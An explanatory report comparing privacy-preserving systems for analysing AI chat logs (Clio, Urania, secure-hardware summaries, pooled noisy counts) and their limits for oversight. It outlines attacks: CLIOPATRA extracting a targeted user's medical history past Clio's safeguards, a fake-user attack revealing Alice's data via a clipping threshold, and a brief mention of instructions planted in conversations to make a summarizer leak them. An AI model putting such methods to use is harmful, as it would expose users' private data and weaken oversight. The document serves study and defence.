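Anthropic's Clio system, now called Anthropic Insights, uses a language model to answer a set of questions about each conversation in a sample. It groups similar answers, drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and has a model write a short description of each remaining group. According to *Clio* (2024), the system reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no group that exposed private data.

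In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that the results depend on how the researchers word a question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. This is a particular problem for oversight. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will find one in each, and that the descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues. Anthropic also altered or removed a few groups of conversations that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the conversations in each study.

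Clio has no formal limit on what its output reveals. Its counts are exact, so a reader can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration, even though Clio suppressed that category. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to information about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

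Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published groups and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an outsider could get past Clio's layered safeguards and extract a targeted user's medical history from a local copy of the system in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system impractical, partly because it doesn't disclose the period a study covers until afterwards. The two findings concern different attackers, and *CLIOPATRA* is the better guide to what could happen as more outsiders gain access.

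Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds differential privacy into similar steps. It groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each group, and drops the small ones. For each remaining group, it counts keywords from a fixed list, adds noise to the counts, and gives a language model only the top keywords to write a summary from. This model never sees the conversations, so an instruction planted in one cannot make it repeat a conversation.

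Urania loses rare topics in exchange for privacy. At settings that add up to ε = 17 per conversation, its summaries covered 72% of the topics that a version of Clio without formal privacy found. At ε = 5 they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Model judges preferred the private summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 in another test. The judges' preference doesn't help an overseer who needs a topic that the private summaries left out.

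More data makes a much stronger guarantee practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM …* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's image tools. It reports about 800 groups of conversations and many comparisons between them at a total ε of at most 0.04. That ε still applies to a single conversation, so someone with 100 conversations in the period has an ε of up to 4.

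Urania leaves the raw logs with the provider. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a sister system for phones in which even the provider can't read the raw data. It uses the kind of secure hardware on which Google now trains its keyboard models. There, a small language model sorts each upload into a category, such as the topic of a voice recording, and the system wipes its working memory before the next upload. A published program then adds noise to the totals. The privacy guarantee covers one upload, and side channels are a weakness here too.

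Cheu and colleagues also explain why the clipping threshold needs noise of its own, which DDP-SA's median lacks. Suppose the program limits how many topics each person can contribute to, and sets the limit at the 83rd value out of 100. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice has one topic or two adds 82 fake people with one topic and 17 with two. The 83rd value is then Alice's, so the limit reveals how many topics she has. Their system therefore estimates the threshold with noise, using a random part of the data that it leaves out of the final counts.

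| System | Who holds the raw data | Formal limit on what the output reveals | Main weakness for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | The provider | None | Misleading categories, and possible leaks |
| Urania | The provider | Yes, per conversation | Loses rare topics |
| Google's summaries in secure hardware | The provider, in encrypted form | Yes, per upload | Depends on the hardware |
| Noisy sum through share servers | Each company | Yes, per company | Nobody can check that the answers are true |

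Several providers could combine two of these. They would agree on a public list of topics, and each would count its own conversations on each topic, cap the counts, add noise and send shares to the servers, as the 100 developers did. This would show how common a known kind of misuse is across the industry without any provider revealing its own figure. It would miss any kind of misuse not on the list, so an overseer would still need someone who is allowed to read the logs.
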